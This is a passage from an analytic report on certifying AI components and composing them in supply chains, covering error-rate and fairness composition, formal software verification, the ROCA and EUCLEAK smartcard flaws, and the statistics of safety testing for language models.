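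A certificate that names its conditions of use can also make duties clearer. The transcription model's certificate could list the version and the accents tested, and require hospitals to try the model on recordings of their own doctors before using it and after every update. When the sepsis model failed, an investigator could ask whether the supplier had announced the update and whether the hospital had repeated the test. Cooper and colleagues observe that a supplier's duty to state a component's limits is often hard to separate from a user's duty to check that it is suitable. Written conditions would settle part of this in advance, though not who is legally liable. Cooper and colleagues also favour audits at each stage of development over a single audit at the end, because staged audits could help trace a harm to the stage where it began.

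Written duties are of little use if the people who have them cannot carry them out. Nguyen and colleagues call it "nominal responsibility" when someone is responsible on paper but has no authority to intervene. They also found practitioners who were unaware of the standards that applied to them. This problem came up in 20 passages of the interviews but in none of the 15 papers they reviewed. They think a clear allocation of duties, combined with tracking, can overcome diffusion of responsibility inside an organisation. Overcoming many of the other obstacles they identify would require new rules, different liability regimes or changed incentives.

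For the hiring firm, this means giving an employee the job of checking the finished tool against each certificate's conditions, and the power to delay the launch if it does not meet them. Otherwise the conditions may be left to a contractor, as some of the ethics paperwork was.

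## Do certified properties survive when components are combined?

The hiring firm might check the certificates and find that every component is the version its assessor tested and that the conditions of use look reasonable. The finished tool could still fail, because no assessor examined what happens when one component's output becomes another's input. How much of the suppliers' assurance still holds depends on the property. A low error rate carries over with some loss if the components fit together, but fairness can disappear altogether.

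### Assumptions and guarantees

Engineers who build software from separate parts use a method known as assume-guarantee reasoning. The supplier of a component *M* states an assumption *A* about its inputs and a guarantee *G* about its outputs, and vouches for *G* only while *A* holds. Engineers write this as ⟨*A*⟩ *M* ⟨*G*⟩. When the document reader feeds the language model, the rule for joining them is:

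If ⟨*A*₁⟩ reader ⟨*G*₁⟩ and ⟨*A*₂⟩ model ⟨*G*₂⟩, and *G*₁ implies *A*₂, then ⟨*A*₁⟩ reader + model ⟨*G*₂⟩.

As with the microcontroller certified for an assumed car, the integrator only has to check that *G*₁ implies *A*₂, meaning that whatever the reader's supplier guarantees is enough to satisfy the model's assumptions. A chain of five components requires four such checks.

Suppose the CV reader's supplier guarantees that every date will appear in the right field, exactly as the applicant wrote it. The model's certificate assumes that dates are in day-month-year order. If an American applicant writes 01/12/2020 for a job that began on 12 January, the model will read the date as 1 December, almost eleven months later. It may then penalise the applicant for an employment gap that never existed. Both certificates are accurate, but the CV reader's guarantee (*G*₁) does not cover the order of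 day and month, so it does not imply the model's assumption (*A*₂).

The rule also requires that the chain not loop back on itself. If recruiters' decisions later become training data for the model, the model's guarantee depends partly on its own earlier output. The integrator then needs a separate argument that the guarantee holds at the start and continues to hold as the loop repeats.

Suppliers can often state exactly what assumption a certified property depends on for conventional software, but for a learned component the assumption is usually something like "the inputs resemble the test data". Nobody can verify that by looking at a single input, such as one CV, so integrators have to work with failure rates.

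### Five components at one per cent

Suppose the tool is a chain of five components, each of which fails on at most 1% of the inputs it actually receives. Let *F*₁ to *F*₅ stand for the failures of the five components on a given CV. If the joints fit and no component fails, the result is right, so

*P*(wrong result) ≤ *P*(*F*₁) + *P*(*F*₂) + … + *P*(*F*₅) ≤ 5 × 0.01 = 0.05.

A chain of five components, each right on 99% of CVs, is right at least 95% of the time, whether or not the failures are independent. It is right exactly 95% of the time if each component fails on different CVs, about 95.1% (0.99⁵) if the failures are independent, and 99% if all five fail on the same CVs. The lower bound falls as the chain gets longer, to 50% for fifty such components.

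The calculation holds only if each component's certified failure rate applies to the inputs it actually receives. A certificate gives the failure rate on the assessor's test inputs. If the assessor tested the CV reader on typed CVs and applicants send photographs of handwritten ones, the reader might fail on all of them. The calculation then gives no useful bound on the chain's failure rate, however good the other four components are.

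The integrator can sometimes recover a weaker bound. If she knows that one CV in ten is a photograph and the rest resemble the test set, the reader fails on at most 0.9 × 1% + 10% = 10.9% of CVs. The other components add at most 4%, so the chain is right at least 85.1% of the time. More generally, if no kind of input is more than *k* times as common in use as it was in the test, the failure rate is at most *k* times the certified one. This is why Durand and colleagues want an aircraft's test images to follow the same distribution as the conditions it will fly in.

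Combining components can change the inputs a component receives even if the applicants stay the same. To save money, the firm might let a simple program decide the easiest 90% of applications and send only the hardest 10% to the language model. Suppose the model's certified error rate is 1% over all applications, but all its errors fall in the hardest 10%. It will now be wrong on 10% of the applications it receives, ten times the certified rate, even though the model is unchanged and its certificate is accurate.

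When one component is meant to catch another's mistakes, it matters a great deal whether they fail independently. If two filters each miss 1% of abusive outputs and their misses are independent, both miss only one in 10,000. But if they miss the same outputs, the second filter adds nothing, and certifying each filter separately cannot rule this out. The Xwing team surrounded its neural network with conventional software, which is likely to fail for different reasons. Two filters derived from the same language model would be much more likely to fail together.

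### Two fair filters and an unfair tool

Suppose the firm buys two filters that pick out promising applicants. The applicants belong to two equally qualified groups, A and B, and each filter is certified to pass half of each group. In group A, both filters pass the same people. In group B, each filter passes exactly the people the other rejects.

| | Passed by filter 1 | Passed by filter 2 | Passed by both | Passed by at least one |
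|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Group B | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |

A tool that requires people to pass both filters accepts half of group A and nobody from group B. If passing either filter is enough, the tool favors group B instead.

Such a complete reversal is unlikely in practice, but the pass rates alone do not exclude it. If two filters pass fractions *p* and *q* of a group, the share that passes both can lie anywhere between max(0, *p* + *q* − 1) and min(*p*, *q*). When both filters pass 90% of each group, the combined pass rates can differ by at most ten percentage points. When both pass 20%, one group could have a combined pass rate of 20% and the other zero. The risk of a large gap is therefore greater for employers who interview only a small share of their applicants. The suppliers could run their filters on a common set of test applicants and release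 the result for each one, so that an integrator could count how many pass both.

Dwork and Ilvento (2018) prove in *Fairness Under Composition* that the problem is general. They work mainly with individual fairness, which requires that people who are similar for the purposes of a task have similar chances of a good outcome. A fair classifier satisfies |*p*ᵤ − *p*ᵥ| ≤ *D*(*u*, *v*) for every two people *u* and *v*, where *p* is each person's chance of a good outcome and *D*(*u*, *v*) measures from 0 to 1 how much they differ for the task.

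Their main example is a website with room for one advertisement. Suppose an employer bids 80% of the time to show a job advert to each of two equally qualified people. A seller of household goods bids 70% of the time for one of them, a new parent, and 10% of the time for the other. These bids are fair for the seller's task if the two people differ enough as customers. If the seller wins whenever both advertisers bid, the new parent sees the job advert with probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 24%, and the other person with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%.

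Changing the rule for ties does not solve the problem in general. Dwork and Ilvento show that, whatever the rule, for any two tasks on which people differ there are classifiers that are fair separately but unfair when they compete. The result does not cover every pair of fair classifiers, but they expect the problem to occur often. They cite field research in which job adverts meant to be gender-neutral reached men and women unevenly because other advertisers wanted women's attention.

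A correction may only move the harm elsewhere. An employer that notices it is reaching too few women can bid more for all of them. It will then reach the women whom the household seller does not want, and the overall figures for men and women may become equal while mothers still don't see the advert. The employer's own tests are unlikely to reveal this, because data on parental status is often missing or illegal to collect.

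### Several chances at the same job

The unit of assessment matters too. Applicants usually apply to several employers, and what matters most to them is whether at least one makes an offer. Dwork and Ilvento analyse the same situation for college admissions. Take two applicants with *D*(*u*, *v*) = 0.1, and suppose that every employer accepts one with probability 30% and the other with probability 20%. Each employer is just within the limit. If the decisions are independent, the chances of at least one offer are:

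| Employers | Applicant with 30% | Applicant with 20% | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 20% | 10 |
| 2 | 51% | 36% | 15 |
| 5 | 83% | 67% | 16 |
| 10 | 97% | 89% | 8 |

The system breaks the fairness limit with two or five employers and meets it again with ten. Dwork and Ilvento prove a useful exception. If a system is already fair and gives everybody at least an even chance of one acceptance, it stays fair when another fair employer joins that also gives everybody at least an even chance. Few applicants for popular jobs have odds that good.

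Measures that compare group averages can also raise a false alarm. In one published example, everyone in group B has a 75% chance of acceptance, while half of group A is certain to be accepted and the other half has a 50% chance. Both groups average 75%. After two independent attempts, the average chance of at least one acceptance is 93.75% in group B and 87.5% in group A, so a test for equal group rates now fails. Yet any two people whose chances differed at first now have chances that are closer together.

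Some arrangements do preserve fairness. The website could pick one advertiser at random for each visitor and run only that advertiser's classifier. With equal odds, both people in the example would see the job advert 40% of the time. The website would show fewer adverts, and the new parent would see an advert 75% of the time instead of 94%, but neither advertiser would have to change anything. An employer that fills its places in the order people apply favours those whose friends on the staff told them early. It can choose fairly if it instead waits for the complete list of applicants and shuffles it before applying a fair classifier.

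Dwork and Ilvento also show that designers can build fair systems from parts that look unfair, so testing the parts alone can't establish whether the whole system is fair. This is a reason not to rely on a component's fairness certificate, but also not to require one for every component. An integrator controls the rule that combines the components, and would often gain more from changing it than from buying a fairer component.

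### Lego bricks and soup

In the cases so far, each component has remained separate within the product. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) begins with a similar case, a hiring tool in which text recognition feeds text extraction, which feeds a model that predicts candidate quality. An integrator who suspects a fault can inspect what passes between the stages.

When a developer fine-tunes a model by continuing its training on new data, the result is a single set of numerical weights, with no boundary between components to inspect. Hopkins and colleagues compare separate components to Lego bricks, which keep their shape and colour when connected, and fine-tuned models to a blended soup. In their formal definition, components are not modular if different sets of ancestor components could have produced the same final behaviour. In that case, an investigator cannot trace the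 behaviour back to the component that caused it.

If the hiring firm fine-tunes its certified language model on past hiring decisions, the assessor's results apply to the original model, not the fine-tuned one in the product. The firm cannot just add an error rate for the new data, because the original model and the data are not two components that run in sequence. It has to test the fine-tuned model, as it would after any retraining.

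Because of the accountability horizon, developers may also not know how their components are related. The firm might buy a fine-tuning dataset without realising that it overlaps with the original model's training data. According to Hopkins and colleagues, the fine-tuned model may then be overconfident on the overlapping cases, and the firm would not know to look for this. The problem could arise even if the dataset and the original model each had a sound certificate.

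Researchers have studied two effects of combining components, both mathematically and in experiments. First, explanations become less faithful as the supply chain gets longer and wider. An employer that passes on each supplier's explanation of its own score may therefore give a rejected applicant a poor account of the final decision. Second, making an upstream model fair by one definition changed the trade-off between fairness and performance for developers who built on it, even if they used a different definition. The researchers stress that this is no reason to give up on fairness upstream, since every upstream choice has consequences. But an integrator can learn little from a base model's fairness certificate about how fair her fine-tuned version can be, or how much accuracy she would lose by making it fair. Some upstream choices cannot be reversed downstream, and then the only remedy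 is to change suppliers.

### One fault in many products

When many products contain the same component, they may all fail on the same people. Suppose a good applicant applies to ten employers, and each employer's tool wrongly rejects 1% of good applicants. If the tools use unrelated models and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.01¹⁰, which is effectively zero. If all ten tools use the same model and make the same errors, the chance is 1%. Each tool has the same error rate in both cases, so even a careful assessment of every finished tool would not reveal the difference unless someone compared the tools.

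The 2026 map of the AI supply chain by Cen and colleagues helps explain how such shared faults arise. The map is a directed network in which a supplier can affect every organisation downstream, including those that have never heard of it. Where a few organisations control the supply of something that many need, a local problem can spread through the whole system. Cen and colleagues use the network to look for these chokepoints, which they see in models, computing power and data.

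An integrator would find it hard to check her two filters against the map. It links organisations rather than model versions, so it could show that both suppliers depend on the same laboratory but not whether they use the same model. More than half of the organisations appear fewer than three times in the data. The map also records dependence rather than failure, so it can't show how often products fail together.

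A component's certificate could fill part of this gap by naming the base model and main datasets used to build it. The integrator could then see when two filters share a base model or dataset and avoid counting them as independent safeguards. Certifiers could also use this information to decide which models to examine most closely, since a fault in a model used in 200 products matters more than the same fault in a model used in two.

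### Proofs for 123 libraries

Conventional software offers better examples of guarantees that carry over. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) explains the method. Many libraries already have short test programs that feed them random data to try to crash them. The project's software turns each test program into a theorem that the test program never crashes. Claude writes a proof, and a separate program, Rocq, checks every step. A typical proof has about 600,000 lines, but hardly anyone needs to read it or to trust Claude.

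The project covered 239 test programs. For each one, Claude proved a theorem that the compiled program ends normally on every input smaller than 64 MB, with no memory error and no failed assertion (a check written into the code by the programmer). Ordinary testing could not establish this. The theorem applies to a program that runs as a single thread, has its libraries built in and was compiled for RISC-V processors. It also relies on a mathematical model of the processor and of Linux, with a fixed memory budget, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes. Where Claude found a bug, it repaired the library and proved the theorem for the repaired version, so customers who still have the old version get no guarantee.

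Most servers use x86 processors, not RISC-V, and a program compiled for x86 is a separate target for verification. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented what Leip believes is the first published proof of this kind for a complete x86 program that uses the standard Linux C library.

Lim and colleagues object that a test program usually calls a library in one fixed way, while customers call it in many ways. They illustrate this with a small made-up library that opens a stream of data, reads from it and closes it. The test program reads once, and the proof that it never crashes is correct. But if a customer opens a 64-byte stream and reads 40 bytes twice, which the library's rules allow, the second read runs 16 bytes past the end. This happens because the library limits each read to the stream's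 total length instead of the number of bytes remaining.

In assume-guarantee terms, the proof assumes that customers use the library the way the test program does. Lim and colleagues examined 29 of the 32 libraries with publicly released proofs and found that the test programs used only 22.1% of a library's functions on average. For cJSON, a library that reads a common data format, the figure was 6.5%. They therefore wrote new test programs that can make any legal sequence of calls, and these reached 89.3% of functions on average. A proof for one of these programs would cover every customer who follows the library's rules, at least for the functions the program includes.

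Nobody has yet proved these larger theorems, and Lim and colleagues offer them as a challenge. The prover would have to find an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every legal call. In the made-up library, the invariant is that the reading position never passes the end of the data. If every legal call preserves it, a customer can make any number of them without a new proof. Unlike the guarantee for the chain of five components, this one does not weaken as calls are added, because each call's failure rate is zero.

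### From one layer to the next

A proof can also connect different layers of a system. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a theorem that covers both xv6, a small operating system, and a program running on top of it. Without such a theorem, the program's proof would have to assume that the operating system behaves correctly. The system has 6,657 lines of code, and AI agents wrote a proof of about 1.6 million lines. In the process, the researchers found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the formal model of the processor.

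The bug in the processor model is a reminder that every proof depends on something it does not cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports another example, in which running a verified version of the compression library zlib on large amounts of test data exposed a memory error in the Lean runtime, which the program needs in order to run. The error did not refute the proof, but a customer would have used the runtime as well as the verified code. The integrator has to know which layers a proof covers and obtain other evidence for the rest.

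### Properties without a specification

These proofs are possible because someone can define the property precisely. A program either reads past the end of its memory or it does not, whoever is using it. Some libraries also have a written standard for what they should do. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Claude proved that the version of zlib in the Linux kernel conforms to the published standard for its data format. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof that it follows a formal account of how Python behaves. To check that account against real Python, the project ran more than 1.7 million random programs through both. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the roughly 850 programs that behaved differently were all known edge cases.

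Harmlessness has no standard definition, and there is no reference program to compare a model with. Anisetti and colleagues see the same problem with robustness, fairness and explainability. Without an agreed definition, a supplier cannot state the guarantee *G*, so the integrator cannot check it against the next component's assumption.

Components that seem harmless separately can also cause harm together. One model might summarise CVs accurately, including a two-year break in employment. Another might rank applicants by recent experience, as the employer asked. The combination could push parents who stayed at home with young children to the bottom of the list, although neither model received any information about children.

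A supplier can guarantee something more precise than harmlessness, such as that its filter blocks every message containing a word on a stated list. Claude or a human engineer could probably prove this, and the guarantee would hold in any product that sends its messages through the filter unchanged. It would help an employer worried about slurs, but the firm would still have to test the assembled tool on realistic applications to find out whether it treats parents fairly.

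## What happened when certified security components were reused

Makers of smartcards, electronic passports and security keys have built their products on certified chips for more than twenty years. Their record is the closest thing to a real test of component certification, because researchers can look up which certified parts each product contains and what later went wrong.

### How a chip gets its certificate

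The main scheme is Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, in use since about 2000. A certification report from BSI (2025), Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, shows how it works for a family of security chips made by Infineon. (The British standards body BSI is a different organisation.)

The supplier first writes a security target, which describes the product, the threats it should withstand and the security functions the supplier claims it has. Suppliers usually start from a protection profile, a template for one class of products, such as security chips. Eurosmart, the European association of the digital security industry, reports in *BSI-CC-PP-0084-V2-2026 and BSI-CC-PP-0125-2026* (2026) that it developed the latest profile for such chips and that BSI certified it. The industry therefore drafts the requirements for its own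 products, and a public authority approves them.

The security target also states an evaluation assurance level from 1 to 7, which determines how thoroughly evaluators examine the product. Infineon's chips were evaluated at level 6. An accredited laboratory, in this case TÜV Informationstechnik, examines the product. It repeated Infineon's own tests, ran others and tried to attack the chips. None of the attacks succeeded, provided that customers take all the measures Infineon requires. BSI supervised the work and issued the certificate.

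The certificate covers only the listed versions of the hardware, firmware and software libraries, in the configurations the laboratory evaluated. It excludes some functions that come with the chips, for which BSI notes that "User discretion is advised." The certificate is valid for five years. Infineon must tell BSI immediately about any vulnerability it or anyone else discovers, and BSI can revoke the certificate. BSI gives no warranty and does not endorse the product.

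Other countries may not fully recognise a certificate. Under the international agreement described in Common Criteria's *Certified Products*, they generally recognise evaluations only up to level 2, unless the product follows a jointly developed protection profile. Several European countries have a separate agreement under which they recognise the Infineon certificate in full. A 2024 regulation also established the EU's own Common Criteria scheme, and only national authorities may certify at its "high" level, according to BSI's *Certification Report EUCC-3087-2026-02-0001* (2026).

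### Building a card on a certified chip

A card maker adds an operating system and an application to the chip, and wants a certificate for the finished card. In a composite evaluation, the laboratory relies on a report that the chip's evaluators wrote for this purpose instead of examining the chip again. It checks that the card's software uses the chip as its guidance requires, and so, in effect, that the card satisfies the assumptions made in the chip's evaluation. For example, customers can order the Infineon chips with a login method for loading software that offers no protection against impostors. A card maker that chooses this method has to provide the protection itself.

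This check can fail. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) describes a certified smartcard, Athena IDProtect, that contained a certified cryptographic library. The library offered both secure and fast functions, and its security target made clear that the fast ones lacked protection against certain attacks. The card's developers had probably used the fast functions by mistake. The card leaked its secret keys even though the library's documents were accurate.

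Attack methods also improve after an evaluation, so the German and Dutch authorities require re-evaluation of the oldest certificate in a composite chain every 18 months. *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) found that 1% of Dutch-certified smartcards and 23% of German-certified ones broke this rule. The true figures may be somewhat lower, because authorities do not publish every re-evaluation.

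### Matching certificates to known flaws

For the *sec-certs* study, researchers at Masaryk University collected 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates from the official Common Criteria website. Their program converted the accompanying documents to text and searched them for details such as certificate numbers, algorithms and software libraries. It then compared each product's title with entries in the US National Vulnerability Database, which lists publicly known flaws and the product versions they affect. A match required the same supplier, a compatible version number and a very similar name.

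Two of the researchers checked the matches for 100 certificates by hand and found that 89% were correct. In the whole collection, 362 products (about 7%) had at least one known flaw, and 88 of these still had active certificates. About 59% of the flaws became public after certification, and the other 41% were already public when the authority issued the certificate. Some of the products in the second group may have contained a patch, but the certification documents often do not record patches.

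The researchers also examined whether stricter evaluation went with fewer or milder flaws, counting only flaws that became public while the certificate was valid. They used a rank correlation, which is −1 if stricter evaluation always goes with fewer or milder flaws and 0 if there is no such tendency. The overall assurance level had a correlation of −0.28 with the average severity of the flaws, but no significant correlation with their number.

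Six of nine more specific requirements were associated with milder flaws. The correlations were strongest, at about −0.35, for vulnerability assessment and the two requirements on configuration management (keeping track of the versions and parts that make up a product). Test coverage, independent testing and the functional specification had correlations between −0.24 and −0.33. Seven of the nine requirements were also associated with fewer flaws, but these correlations, at −0.08 or closer to zero, were too weak to have much practical meaning.

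Janovsky and colleagues call the relationship with severity strong, which overstates correlations of this size. Suppliers that apply for strict evaluations may already be more careful or make simpler products. Without a comparison group of uncertified products, the study cannot show that certification prevents flaws.

The researchers consider their count of flaws a lower bound, since many flaws never reach the database. However, some matches are wrong, and the count includes flaws in parts of a product that the certification did not cover. Such exclusions can make a certificate nearly useless to a buyer. For example, the evaluation of one certified network camera assumed that no attacker could connect a device to the camera's local network.

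Smartcard makers rarely report flaws to this database, which is the most serious limitation for the question of reuse. The researchers found only two distinct flaws in certified smartcards, so they left smartcards out of the correlations. The severity figures therefore exclude the industry that reuses certified components most.

### How far one flaw can reach

For *Chain of trust*, the same group mapped the references among 5,394 certified products. It recorded a link whenever one product's documents cited another's certificate, and found 2,712. A citation may mean that a product reuses a certified component or only that it succeeds an earlier version. Two researchers classified 400 links by hand, and the group used these to train a model that labelled the rest with an error rate of about 10%.

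Of the 5,394 products, 1,659 (31%) cited at least one other. Among smartcards, 62% reused a certified component, but among products unrelated to smartcards fewer than 3% did. Even operating systems, which contain far more code than a smartcard, rarely rely on certified parts. Reuse has become normal in one industry with simple, layered products but remains rare elsewhere, so it may not spread quickly through AI.

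Janovsky and colleagues define a component's reach as the number of certified products that depend on it, directly or through other components. An Infineon chip had the largest reach, at 77 products. Together, the ten components with the largest reach affected 196 other products and, in November 2023, 23% of all smartcards with valid certificates. Components with a larger reach tended to have higher assurance levels, so to some extent the stricter evaluations go to the components where a mistake would do the most harm.

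To estimate how far a flaw might spread, the researchers divided the map into clusters of connected products and read the documents around the most widely used component in each. They left out the largest cluster, which had 707 products, because it was too big to check by hand. On average, a serious flaw in the central component could spread to about 70% of its cluster. Fewer products might actually be at risk, since a card may never use the flawed function.

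### ROCA and Estonia's identity cards

The chip with 77 dependent products contained the library that caused ROCA, a flaw that researchers at Masaryk University made public in 2017. The library generated weak encryption keys, so an attacker could work out a secret key from the matching public one. Shortly before the full publication, CRoCS's *ROCA*, the discoverers' page, reported about 760,000 confirmed weak keys and estimated that there might be up to a thousand times as many. Other manufacturers had built the chips into their devices, so owners often could not tell from the brand whether their device contained one.

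Estonia's national identity cards, which citizens also use to vote online, were among the vulnerable products. EDRi (2017), a network of digital rights organisations, reports that the Estonian police at first called the cards "completely secure". Estonia later suspended the digital credentials of 750,000 cards and began to replace them. CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2017-023* (2017) gives the number as 760,000.

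An Austrian e-health provider sent a warning to all EU member states in June 2017, but the Estonian government learned of the problem only in early September. Janovsky and colleagues later worked out what the government could have discovered from the certificates. The warning named two card platforms. Their certificates cited two Infineon chips, and more than a hundred other certificates cited the same chips. Estonia's card was not among them, because it used a different Infineon chip with the same library. To find Estonia's card, an investigator would have had to realise that the library was the common element and search again from every chip that contained it.

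References between certificates are very helpful once the investigator knows what to look for. *Do security certification schemes improve security?* (Janovsky 2022) follows one short chain from a chip with the flawed library to a similar chip certified a year later, and from there to three products with French certificates. The group's software links 16 certificates directly to ROCA and finds 119 more that cite those 16. Searching the official website for the library's version number finds 32. However, the group built its software after the event and admits that affected products are easier to find when one already knows they exist.

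### EUCLEAK and about 80 evaluations

*EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) described another flaw in Infineon's cryptographic library, this time in the code that creates digital signatures. Roche, who works at the French security company NinjaLab, showed that a skilled attacker with expensive equipment and a few minutes' physical access to a device could extract its secret key and later make a working copy of the device. The flaw had existed for 14 years, and about 80 top-level Common Criteria evaluations had missed it.

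The library was in Infineon's TPMs, chips that help computers start up securely, and in the YubiKey 5, a popular security key for logging in to websites. Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03* (2024) rated the problem as moderate. Swissbit also published an advisory for its own keys, *Security Advisory SB-2024-01* (2024). Roche advised people to keep using their security keys because they still protect against phishing, a far more common threat.

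Other certified products did not have the flaw. STMicroelectronics announced that its certified chips used a different method for the calculation. According to heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack*, BSI found that German identity cards were safe because they do not combine Infineon's chips with Infineon's library. A list of all products with Infineon chips would therefore have included some that were not affected.

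Roche had told Infineon, Yubico and the French and German authorities about the flaw in April 2024. By July, Infineon had a working patch and offered him a patched chip to test. He declined because he could not have verified the patch without the source code, and left that to the evaluation laboratory, which would have access to the code. To his knowledge, the patched library had not yet passed an evaluation when he published his findings.

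BSI later issued new certificates for three TPM products with updated software, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*. It also recertified other chip families on Roche's list, although these may have been routine renewals. One was recertified in October 2024, according to sec-certs' *Comparing certificates*, and another received BSI's certificate *EUCC-3087-2025-12-0001* (2025). The new certificates do not help a company whose devices contain the old software, and in most cases nobody can update the library on a chip already in use. BSI told heise online that manufacturers inform their own customers about possible updates, and that some products "may need to be handled in accordance with risk management". The owner of a YubiKey with old firmware can only replace it or accept the risk.

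### Missed flaws and useful records

Both cases support the critics of component certification. Card makers relied on evaluations that had missed a flaw, and composite evaluation was unlikely to catch it, because it is designed to avoid examining the chip again. Because reuse is cheaper, manufacturers also have a reason to choose the same few certified chips, so one missed flaw affects more products.

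If each of the 80 evaluations that missed the EUCLEAK flaw had had an independent 5% chance of finding it, the chance of all 80 missing it would have been less than 2% (0.95⁸⁰). Either each evaluation's chance was much lower than 5%, or the evaluators kept overlooking the same thing, or both. Re-evaluations often reuse earlier results, and Janovsky and colleagues note that the same laboratory usually carries them out. An integrator should therefore not treat five certificates for the same component as five independent confirmations.

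Even so, the flaws do not show that card makers would have been safer without certification. Each would have had to trust Infineon or examine the chip on its own, probably with less expertise and without the source code. The record contains no group of similar uncertified chips for comparison.

There is stronger evidence that the certificates are useful as records. Roche used public certification documents to work out which Infineon chip families contained the library. The researchers who found an earlier flaw in Google's Titan security key spent half a day to a day searching such documents for similar products, and the sec-certs group did the same task in 15 minutes with its software. In the Athena case, the library's security target revealed the probable cause.

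These benefits came from the published lists of components and versions rather than from the laboratory's verdict. A public register of components could provide many of the same benefits at much lower cost, if suppliers filled it in honestly. Certification gives suppliers a reason to publish the information, and an outsider checks it. But Common Criteria documents were a poor register until researchers reorganised them. Certificate number formats differ between countries, and most of the information is in PDF files. The sec-certs group recommends unique numbers, machine-readable component lists and a stated reason whenever a certificate ends early.

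### From chips to learned models

A certification scheme for AI would need similar records. Estonia's card shared only a library with the products in the warning, which is another reason for an AI component's certificate to name its base model and version. If researchers discover that a short phrase makes one version of a freely available model ignore abuse, the hiring firm needs to know whether the supplier of its safety filter used that version.

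However, references between certificates would be less useful to investigators for learned models than for chips. A chip works the same way in every card, but a flaw in a base model may survive fine-tuning, disappear or get worse. Investigators could use the references to identify which products to test again, but not to determine which ones are faulty.

Evaluators also have an easier task with chips. Roche explains that manufacturers keep secure chips simple, with few functions, so that there is less to attack and audit. Evaluators know what counts as failure, because no product may leak a secret key. Language models offer neither advantage. If about 80 evaluations could miss a flaw in a product designed for easy auditing, evaluators of language models will probably miss more.

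Chips and AI models also differ in how they can be repaired. Infineon could fix EUCLEAK by strengthening one safeguard in one calculation. A developer whose model underrates foreign degrees usually cannot find a single faulty step to correct, and retraining the model may change its behaviour elsewhere. But a supplier that runs the model on its own servers can replace it for every customer at once, which no chip maker can do for cards already issued.

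Outsiders found both ROCA and EUCLEAK. Outsiders may be even more useful in AI, since many model flaws show up in ordinary use, without laboratory equipment. A certification scheme for models could adopt BSI's rule that the certificate holder must report flaws no matter who finds them. If one integrator noticed that the filter let abuse through in French, the supplier would have to tell the certification body, which could then warn the filter's other customers.

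## Does a test result still hold after the test?

The laboratories that missed the EUCLEAK flaw were examining a chip that would stay the same for years, but a learned model, its settings and its users may all be different a month after the test. Evidence about such a model comes mostly from running it on sample inputs, and even on the day of the test, a perfect score proves less than most buyers would expect.

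### What 3,000 clean trials prove

An assessor runs the hiring firm's safety filter on 3,000 messages, drawn independently and at random from the kind it will meet in use, and sees no failure. If the filter's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of a clean result in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At the usual 95% confidence, the assessor can rule out any rate that would make a clean result less than 5% likely. The highest rate left satisfies

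(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 3,000 trials the bound is 0.1%. The filter may be far better than that, but the test cannot exclude 1,000 failures in a million uses.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
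|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3 |

Models can differ measurably even when both rarely fail. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) used evaluations of a million trials on templates of school mathematics questions. On one template, OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b failed 0.0254% of the time and a specialised mathematics model failed 0.0614% of the time. A test of 3,000 questions would find no failures about 47% of the time for the first model and 16% for the second, so certificates based on such a test could easily be identical for both.

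*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much a clean result should change an assessor's mind. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, the research arm of a company that sells security testing, but anyone can check the arithmetic. An assessor needs 299 clean trials to be 95% confident that a fault appears in fewer than 1% of answers, so AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts, is large enough for that purpose. But a clean run through all 520 prompts lowers the odds that a model fails once in 1,000 answers, rather than once in 2,000, by only 23%. Public benchmarks can therefore support certificates about common faults but not about rare, catastrophic ones.

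A certificate also has to define what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates failures in service by multiplying the failure rate by the expected number of uses, and repeats the estimate with three definitions of failure. The reliability ranking of two models, GPT-OSS and Gemma, depends on whether gibberish counts as a failure. GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.10% of its answers, while Gemma produced almost none but failed to refuse in 14.14%.

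### Where the bound lapses

The rule of three assumes independent trials. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) ran each prompt three times on several models. No failure occurred in 81.7% of prompt-model pairs, and a small group of prompts accounted for most of the failures. An assessor who runs 100 prompts 30 times each may therefore learn little more from those 3,000 trials than from 100. In the extreme case, where each prompt either always fails or never does, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3% instead of 0.1%.

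A test result also depends on test inputs that resemble the real ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) addresses a separate problem of scale. Even when the inputs match, a model may answer many thousands of times more queries in service than in the test, so rare failures first appear after release. The paper's method helps by giving each test query a continuous risk score and extrapolating from these scores to the larger number of queries. The forecast still depends on test queries that resemble those in service.

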